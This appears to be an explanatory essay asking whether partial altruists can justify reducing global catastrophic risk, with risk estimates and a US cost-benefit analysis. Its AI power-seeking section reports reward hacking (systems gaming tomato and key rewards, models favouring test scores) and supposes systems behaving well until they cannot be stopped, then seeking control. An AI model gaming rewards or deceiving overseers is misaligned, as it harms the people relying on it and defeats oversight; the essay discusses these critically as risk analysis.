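# Can reducing global catastrophic risk be justified without longtermism, by people who favour their own group or generation?

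## What does the question mean?

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Researchers worry most about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Authors use different minimum death tolls. Shulman and Thornley use 5 billion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The two categories only partly overlap. A nuclear war that killed 6 billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation, even thousands of years later. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed far fewer people.

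Much of the philosophical case for reducing these risks comes from longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many people do not share that concern, and Baum (2015) collected some of the evidence in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*. In one survey, respondents discounted lives saved 100 years from now at 8% a year, which makes one life today worth about 2,200 lives then. In another study, people gave up more money for close friends and family than for distant acquaintances. A case that depends entirely on future generations gives such people little reason to pay for prevention. They can support it without changing what they care about if the deaths of billions of living people are reason enough.

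### The longtermist argument

In *What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill sums up the case for longtermism in three claims: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and people today can make their lives go better.

1. The future may contain vastly more people than the present.
2. Those future lives count as much as present ones.
3. Extinction would cancel them, and that would be an enormous loss.

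*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives a range of estimates for the number of future people. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, with 10 billion lives per century, 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) people are still to come. The paper's main estimate, which allows some chance of space settlement and of conscious digital minds, is 10<sup>24</sup>. Even on the lower figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point has the same expected value as saving a million lives. People who favour their own group have no special reason to dispute these numbers, which depend on biology, technology and luck, but they can reject either of the other steps.

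In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson states the impartial premise that whether someone is born in 1960 or 2960 changes neither the moral value of their well-being nor the importance of helping them, if helping is equally easy and predictable. Someone partial to their contemporaries denies this, but mild partiality changes little. If a person gives each future life a thousandth of the weight of a present one, the 100 trillion future people still weigh as much as 100 billion present people, more than twelve times the 8 billion now alive. The two sides are level only if the weight falls to about one in 12,500, or far less on the larger estimate. Greaves and MacAskill accept that some plausible accounts of partiality favour contemporaries, but doubt that these discount the future steeply enough to defeat longtermism. The hard test for a case without longtermism is therefore whether it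 works for someone who gives future generations zero or very near zero weight.

Others reject the claim that extinction would be a loss to the people it prevents. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, gave the economist's version of that claim in a lecture on the Australian Treasury (2026) website, describing extinction as the loss of the entire future stream of welfare and not simply a very large shock. Alexandrie and Eden recount in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that the same thought led the philosopher Derek Parfit to judge the gap between 99% and 100% of humanity dying larger than the gap between no deaths and 99%. A critic can reply that people who never exist miss nothing. This reply involves no favouritism, since someone can weigh everybody who ever lives equally and still see no value in there being more of them. But Greaves and MacAskill point out that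 the reply has a limit. If a hostile AI or a dictator took control of a civilisation that went on to have a huge population, many future people would exist with or without the takeover, and it would affect how well their lives went.

Longtermists also differ over how much the argument proves. Strong longtermism is the view that far-future effects are the most important feature of our actions today. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, MacAskill was very confident that the long-term future should be one priority among several, but less willing to defend in public the claim that it matters most. He has written that the thought of helping unknown future people at first "left me cold". Shulman and Thornley add a political objection. If a government treated the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, it would have to demand extreme sacrifices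 from living citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

### Partial altruism

Partial altruism, as the term is used here, means caring about others' good while giving more weight to a favoured group than to everyone else. It is not an established label in the literature. A simple sum makes the idea exact:

V(a) = w<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub>(a) + w<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub>(a) + … + w<sub>n</sub>b<sub>n</sub>(a)

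V(a) is the value of an act a, b<sub>i</sub>(a) is the benefit that person i can expect from it (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability), and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight given to that person's good. An impartial altruist gives everyone the same weight, while a partial altruist gives members of the favoured group a high weight, say 1, and everyone else a low weight or zero.

Suppose someone must choose between saving 100 compatriots and saving 1,000 foreigners. If they give each compatriot a weight of 1 and each foreigner a weight of 0.05, saving the compatriots counts for more, by 100 to 50. If they instead give each foreigner a weight of 0.2, saving the foreigners counts for more, by 200 to 100. Favouritism leads them to save the compatriots only when the ratio between the weights is larger than the ratio between the numbers of people.

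The favoured group may be oneself alone, one's family, one's country or the present generation, which means everyone alive now, whatever their age. Someone who counts only themselves is not an altruist, but the same calculation applies to them as the limiting case. Whichever group a person picks, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity will probably kill many of its members, so even narrow groups have a stake in prevention. That stake shrinks with the group, but the cost of a given measure does not. Americans make up about 4% of the people alive, so a person who counts only Americans counts about 4% of the benefit to the whole present generation. Whether the measure is still worth its cost depends on how large that benefit is and whether others share the cost.

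### Two person-affecting views

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that deals with the value of creating people. The online article *Population Ethics* defines the total view as the view that the best population is the one with the most total well-being. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, so creating extra happy people has little or no value in itself. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) illustrates the contrast by noting that, on the total view, creating a person who lives 50 happy years is just as good as adding 50 happy years to an existing person's life.

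Lewis distinguishes two versions of the person-affecting view. In the first, only people alive now matter morally. In the second, everyone who will exist whatever we do matters, including people not yet born.

The two versions disagree about, for example, a bomb hidden in a city and set to explode in 100 years, when it will kill a million people. Someone who counts only people alive now must regard the harm as close to nil, because almost none of them will still be there. If we count everyone who will exist anyway, the bomb is a massacre, because the million victims will be living in the city whether or not it goes off, and it will cut their lives short. Neither version counts the children the victims would later have had as part of the loss, since those children's existence depends on whether the bomb goes off.

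Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment on Lewis's post that small changes in what people do today affect who meets whom and when couples conceive. The effects spread until everyone not yet conceived is a different individual from the one who would otherwise have lived. Read strictly, almost no future person will exist "whatever we do", so the wider version becomes practically the same as the narrower one. To keep them distinct, defenders of the wider version have to count places in the population instead of particular individuals. They could say, for example, that the city will have a million residents, whoever they turn out to be.

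The choice of version hardly matters for a catastrophe next year, because nearly all the victims would be people already alive, but it matters a great deal for one in 2090. One commenter on the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* noted that over a century the people alive now gradually die and are replaced, while those who remain have fewer years left to lose. Anyone who counts only people alive today should therefore care much more about dangers in the next decade or two than about later ones.

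Extinction can still matter a great deal on a person-affecting view. The blog post *How important is population ethics* (2014) poses a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria, which is virtually certain to succeed, and averting a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With 7 billion people alive, averting the war saves 700 million lives in expectation, so both those who count only the living and those who hold the total view choose it. If the chance of war is only 1%, the expected saving falls to 70 million, and people who count only the living should save the people from malaria, while holders of the total view should still avert the war. Disagreement about whether future people count therefore affects the decision only when averting the war would save fewer living people than the alternative, or about as many.

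### Risk, money and time

A percentage point measures an absolute change in probability, so a fall from 2% to 1% is one percentage point even though the risk has halved. In his model, Lewis supposes a 1% risk of extinction over a century and a project that cuts it "by 1%". This relative cut lowers the risk to 0.99%, a fall of 0.01 percentage points. If extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive, the project would still prevent 800,000 deaths in expectation.

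Counting deaths treats a child and a 90-year-old alike, so some analysts count life-years, the years people would otherwise have lived. Lewis used a world population of 7.6 billion, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or about 247 billion life-years in total.

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's cost with the money value that the people affected place on its benefits. For policies that save lives, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum people will together pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. If each of 10,000 people will pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they will together pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. US agencies use figures of about that size. As Shulman and Thornley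 explain, researchers estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The VSL describes how people trade money against small risks, not what a person is worth. Citizens may also pay to uphold their moral commitments, beyond what serves their own interests, and the VSL does not include this altruistic willingness to pay.

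The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of later costs and benefits. At 3% a year, a benefit of $1 million ten years away counts as about $744,000 today, and at 7% as about $508,000. Over a century, the 7% rate reduces it to roughly $1,150. Discounting therefore acts much like the weights in the formula for partial altruism, with weights that shrink the later a benefit comes. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails if welfare itself loses value at even a modest yearly rate merely because it comes later. Benefits to living people mostly arrive within decades, so they keep a good part of their value after discounting.

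Baum reports that Richard Posner, a US judge, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that some measures against extinction are worthwhile even if only the current generation and the next one count. A reader replying to Lewis quoted an estimate cited in Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) that the values ordinarily placed on a life would justify spending $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity expected to die out within a generation.

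### Three meanings of "justified"

"Justified" can mean that spending on prevention is worth its cost, is the best use of the resources, or is a duty. The answer can depend on which of these is meant and on which group a person favours.

Suppose a programme costs $8 billion and lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points, which saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Its cost per life saved, counting only people alive now, is $10,000. About 33,000 of those people are Americans. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, saving them is worth $330 billion before discounting, so the programme is worth many times its cost even to someone who counts only Americans. Whether it is the best use of $8 billion depends on the alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that antimalarial bed nets save a life for around $4,000. Someone who gives all living people equal weight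 should therefore prefer the nets, if they remain as cheap at that scale. Someone who counts only Americans would see no benefit in bed nets in Africa, and would have to compare the programme with spending on road safety or health care at home.

Much apparent disagreement in the literature comes from confusing these claims. Shulman and Thornley maintain that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophe even if future generations do not matter at all. In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, posted as EJT (2024), Thornley also writes that if such views are true, effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money) are probably spending far too much on existential risk. The two statements are compatible because a government can be spending too little by the standard it applies to road safety while a donor looking for the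 cheapest way to save a life anywhere has better options. Lewis made the same distinction when he called risk reduction a good buy on a person-affecting view but unlikely to be the best one.

Showing that people have a duty to reduce the risk requires a further argument. A person may have excellent reasons of self-interest to support prevention and yet wrong nobody by declining, while a government may owe its citizens protection even where the same money would save more lives abroad. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish claims about value from claims about what people ought to do. They connect the two with the principle that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Their own estimate of the stakes includes the vast number of future lives. Partial altruists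 who leave those lives out can still use the principle, but they must show that the stakes within their favoured group are high enough. Contractualists hold that an act is right if the agent can justify it to each affected person individually, so they would not infer a duty from 800,000 expected lives saved without knowing how the programme would benefit and burden each person.

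## How likely are people alive today to die in a global catastrophe?

No event has killed 5 billion people, so nobody can work out the risk of a global catastrophe by counting past cases. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on published estimates, which are based on near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, extrapolation from smaller disasters and trends in technology. Estimates for the same danger can differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because researchers disagree and partly because they asked about different death tolls and periods.

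### Estimates for the next century

Shulman and Thornley start from the estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years that the philosopher Toby Ord published in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10%, based on a 50% chance that AI reaches human level by 2120 and a 20% chance that an existential catastrophe follows. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3%, and the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, since humanity would probably recover eventually. He estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, which is the relevant figure for anyone concerned with the people the war would kill.

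Shulman and Thornley's figure for nuclear war is around 3%, but other estimates are higher. Metaculus, an online forecasting community, put the chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070 at 11%. A war counts if, for example, two countries each detonate at least 50 sizeable weapons outside their own territory, which might kill far fewer than 5 billion people. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez combined expert and forecaster estimates to get a 0.38% chance per year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If that rate stayed constant, the chance would be 3.7% over a decade and 32% over a century, six times Ord's figure. Martin Hellman estimated the chance of a war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis at 0.02% to 0.5% per year, which compounds to between 2% and 39% over a century.

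Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that the world population will fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. They gave a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause of such a fall if it happens, which implies a 7.6% chance of an engineered pathogen causing one. At a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the existential risk from AI before 2070 at more than 10%.

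### From a century to a decade

Shulman and Thornley turn Ord's figures into one American's chance of dying in the next ten years. The calculation has four steps.

1. Ord's figures imply a 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, 97% for an engineered pandemic and 95% for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, the risk per decade is the x that satisfies (1 − x)<sup>10</sup> = 0.83. This gives x ≈ 1.85%.
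3. A global catastrophe, by their definition, kills at least 5 billion people, and the world will have fewer than 9 billion until 2035. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's risk is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or about 1.03%.
4. About 6.45% of Americans alive today will die of something else within the decade. Allowing for them leaves 0.96%, or roughly 1%.

That is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

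Assuming that these risks are independent affects the estimate less than one might expect. The risks would overlap if nuclear powers went to war over AI, or if someone used AI to design a pandemic pathogen. At the extremes, the total risk for the century would fall to 10% if nuclear war and pandemics happened only in futures that also had an AI catastrophe, and rise to 18% if no two of the three ever happened together. The American's risk per decade would then be between about 0.5% and 1%.

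Correlated errors are a bigger worry. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Someone who overestimates one of these risks probably overestimates all three, so combining the estimates does not cancel out the errors.

The 5/9 is a minimum, and using it could make the estimate too low or too high. If AI and pandemic catastrophes killed everyone, the risk of death would be about 1.5% per decade. But Ord's 10% for AI also includes futures in which AI systems take permanent control and most people live on, which add nothing to anyone's risk of death. The risk also varies by location. A war between great powers would harm the northern hemisphere more than the southern, so Americans are at greater risk from the explosions than New Zealanders.

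### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Among other things, participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and they could earn money by persuading others. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

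Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives median estimates of 12% for AI experts and 2.1% for superforecasters for an AI catastrophe by 2100. For nuclear weapons the medians were closer, at 8% and 4%, as the institute reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* The organisers kept engineered pathogens out of the main tournament for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. The institute asked about them in a separate survey, where the superforecasters' median for a catastrophe was 0.8%.

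These figures give only a rough estimate of personal risk. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly 10% of humanity, the minimum to count as a catastrophe, the superforecasters' medians would imply a 1.8% chance that a given person dies in a catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.2% per decade. The experts' medians would imply about 1% per decade. These are low-end estimates, and Shulman and Thornley's result is close to the experts' and about four times the superforecasters'.

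It is hard to say whether the specialists or the superforecasters deserve more trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The institute has since scored the 38 questions whose answers are known, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, though both underestimated AI progress. Specialists had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. However, the people who did well on the short-run questions had no shared view of the long-run risks.

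There are also reasons to doubt the high estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement worry unusually often about extinction. The wording of a question can also greatly change the answers. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Specialists are probably less affected by wording, but the tournament did not test that.

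More recent surveys have not settled the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 AI models the same question. The models learned from human writing on the subject, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

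The most useful new figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a May and June survey of the institute's standing panel of AI scientists, policy researchers, economists and others. If AI progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, those chances are 5% and 10%. The experts attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid case, compared with about 30% in the slow case.

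Some alarming estimates matter much less here because they count smaller events as catastrophes. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or at least $100 billion of damage, even with no deaths. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so a 10% chance of exactly that many adds roughly 0.001 percentage points to the average person's risk of dying. The forecasts in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) need similar caution, because they are for an event with a threshold of 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045. The median forecast was 5% among 110 specialists and 1% among 41 superforecasters.

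| Who and when | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | No end date | 5% (median) |
| AI experts / superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 12% / 2.1% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow / rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% / 10% |
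| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | 100 years | 3% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Engineered pandemic kills at least 1 billion | By 2100 | 10% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Engineered pathogen cuts population by at least 10% | By 2100 | 7.6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 0.8% |
| Ord, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | 100 years | 5% |
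| Metaculus, 2025 | Thermonuclear war | By 2070 | 11% |
| Nuclear specialists / superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 8% / 4% |
| Nuclear specialists / superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | By 2045 | 5% / 1% |

### Would a nuclear war starve the world?

Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people. Most of the deaths would come from nuclear winter rather than explosions and radiation. Smoke from burning cities would stay in the atmosphere for years, reducing temperatures and rainfall and causing most crops to fail. Drawing on research into nuclear winter, Rodriguez estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation.

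Other scientists doubt the effect on the climate would be so severe. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower chance of nuclear winter and more successful emergency measures against hunger than Rodriguez does, though he still puts expected deaths in the billions. Participants in the 2022 tournament also disagreed. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The models are untested, and their results depend on how many weapons explode, where and in which season. Some forecasters also distrusted the research because many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control, although concern about nuclear winter could equally have led them to campaign.

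If the sceptics are right and a full-scale war would kill 1 billion people, the average risk per decade falls from about 1% to about 0.75%. The risk to Americans would fall by less than most people's, because many of the warheads would be aimed at them. The dispute therefore matters a great deal for estimates of the danger from nuclear war, but less for the total, because Ord's figure for AI contributes the most to it.

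### How much does AI add to the danger from pathogens?

Some natural diseases are very contagious, such as COVID-19, and others are very deadly, such as untreated rabies. Shulman and Thornley see no strong reason why an engineered disease could not be both. Laboratories have accidentally released pathogens many times, and many governments ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. Terrorists have had less success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the technology and expertise.

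AI could supply some of that expertise. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence about newer models or about trained people who need help with only one difficult step. The result also gives little reason to lower Ord's 3% estimate, which he published in 2020, before capable chatbots existed.

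### Will AI systems seek power?

The risk from AI is the most disputed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) collects individual estimates of the chance of disaster, which range from under 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about the danger work through their differences. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

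Values explain little of this disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Two of the guests, LeCun and Yampolskiy, agreed about the current state of AI and regarded extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Someone who counts only people alive today therefore faces the same factual question as a longtermist.

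Much of the case for worry rests on the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would find power useful and so would try to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this moves too quickly between three claims:

- power would help a wide range of agents reach their goals;
- a wide range of agents will pursue power;
- they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

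Only the third would mean catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Those who predict disaster must show that AI systems will care so little about such things that they would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

The usual reply is that developers cannot specify exactly what they want. One AI system, rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur and may go unnoticed, but points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems. Modern language models understand instructions and ordinary morality far better. When he told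 one to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

An AI system's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real power, and Shulman and Thornley point out that a system with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. The faults occur in leading models as well as simple systems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a tendency of leading models to put good test scores ahead of what their designers wanted, though that is a long way from seeking control over humanity. Thorstad shows that a popular argument has a gap, which is a reason to lower the probability but not to set it at zero. If we cut Ord's 10% to 1% and keep his other figures, an American's risk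 is still about 0.5% per decade.

### When the risk falls

The assumption that risk is constant matters most to someone who counts only people alive now. By Lewis's figures, these people have about 32 years left on average. If the 17% risk is spread evenly over the century, the average living person has about a 6% chance of still being alive when a catastrophe strikes, and about a 3% chance of dying in it. If all the risk falls in the next ten years, the chance of dying in a catastrophe is about 9%. If it all falls after 2086, most people alive today will have died of something else before the danger begins.

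Shulman and Thornley suspected that this decade might be safer than later ones, because the critical period for AI and engineered pathogens could be more than ten years away. For AI, that has become harder to believe. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, then brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

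They published quickly and warn that their models may contain errors. Their different methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The evidence from METR is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These forecasters also change their minds often. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of them had moved the expected date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

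Other forecasters expect a longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters in 2022 gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, on a more demanding definition. Their low 2022 estimates of AI risk may be out of date, because they accompanied a belief that such systems were far off.

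A rough calculation shows how much the date matters. It uses Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe once human-level AI exists, and assumes that the catastrophe follows soon after and, as before, kills 5 people in 9.

- **Even spread over a century:** with Ord's 50% chance of such AI by 2120, the risk of dying is about 0.6% in the next decade.
- **The expert panel's dates:** an 80% chance that it comes at all, and a 25% chance that it then comes by 2039, make 20%. The risk of dying by 2039 is about 2%.
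- **The AI Futures Project's dates:** a 35–65% chance before 2028 gives a risk of dying of about 4–7% from AI that arrives by then.

The milestones differ, and catastrophe might come decades after the technology. The 20% is also open to dispute. The panel's experts, asked to imagine rapid progress by 2030, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. If 5 in 9 people died in such a catastrophe, a person's risk of dying in one by 2050 would be about 3%. So someone can accept the early dates and still think the danger is moderate, even before counting the benefits advanced AI might bring to people alive today.

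### A range for personal risk

A reasonable range for the average person's chance of dying in a global catastrophe over the next ten years is about 0.2% to 10%. The low end comes from superforecasters' 2022 estimates, assuming that any catastrophe short of extinction kills no more than a tenth of humanity. The high end assumes that human-level AI is nearly certain to arrive within the decade, that it has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe (Ord's estimate), and that the catastrophe would kill more than half of humanity. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 1% falls between the two. Without counting AI, Ord's figures for pandemics and nuclear war still imply a risk of about 0.4%. Even 0.2% is twice an American's chance of dying in a car accident over the same period.

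## Would a government that counts only its own living citizens pay to reduce the risk?

A 1% risk of death per decade justifies public spending only if the money would lower that risk. Taking the United States as their example, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of preventive measures would pass the test that US agencies already apply to rules on road safety and pollution, which is that the benefits to citizens must exceed the cost.

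### The measures and their price

The government would spend most of the money on reducing the risk from pandemics. It would develop better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause a pandemic, make laboratories safer, and improve forensic methods for identifying whoever released an engineered pathogen. It would also build a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for biological agents that are becoming more common, and so could detect a new disease without anyone knowing in advance what to look for. The body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention would get more staff and, if other countries agreed, the power to investigate suspected breaches.

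To reduce the nuclear risk, the United States would take its land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, try to revive the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, keep AI out of nuclear command systems, and refrain from hacking those of other countries. To reduce the risk from AI, it would fund research on how to make powerful systems do what their developers intend, how those systems work internally, and what rules and institutions are needed to govern them.

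| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic programme in President Biden's 2023 budget request ($88.2 billion for five years, then the same again) | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory ($18.4 billion to build, $10.4 billion a year to run) | $122.4 billion |
| Biological Weapons Convention ($80 million a year) | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear measures | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
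| **Total** | **$319.6 billion** |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. Pandemic measures make up about 94% of the itemised cost, although more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates comes from AI.

### From lives to dollars

Suppose the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. In other words, there is one chance in a thousand that the spending prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points. The rest is arithmetic:

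- **Expected American lives saved:** 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500
- **Value at $7 million per life:** about $1.27 trillion
- **Value after ten years of discounting at 7%:** $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion
- **Share for Americans already alive:** about 80%, or $517 billion

The last step excludes people who would die in a 2035 catastrophe but had not been born by 2025. Even without them, the government gets about $1.29 of benefit for each dollar it spends.

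Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make the package look worse than they think it is. The US Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life (VSL) for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range. The 7% discount rate is the higher of the two that US regulatory reviewers tell agencies to use. The calculation also assumes that the government pays the whole bill on the first day and that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. It leaves out smaller catastrophes that the measures might prevent, and all the foreigners they would save. With the inputs they prefer (a reduction of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is $8.05 trillion, or more than 20 times the cost. The benefit to living Americans alone is about 16 times the cost.

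The package costs each American about $1,200, or $120 a year for ten years, and reduces their chance of dying in a catastrophe during the decade by about 1 in 1,800. Someone who values small cuts in risk at the $7 million rate would pay $3,850 for that reduction today, or about $1,960 if it came in ten years.

### How much must the measures achieve?

The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Its defence is a thought experiment about a huge number of possible worlds. The worlds differ in everything we are unsure about, and each possibility is true in a share of them that matches its likelihood on the evidence. Shulman and Thornley think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. This is a judgement, and they acknowledge that a full defence would need much more detail.

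With a VSL of $7 million and a 7% discount rate, the package's benefits to living Americans cover its cost if it cuts the 1.85% risk of catastrophe per decade by at least 0.077 percentage points, or about 4% of the risk. With a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the threshold is 0.031 points, less than 2% of the risk. The superforecasters' low estimates imply a personal risk of about 0.2% per decade. On those estimates, the package must remove about a fifth of the risk of catastrophe with the first, more cautious inputs, and about a twelfth with the second.

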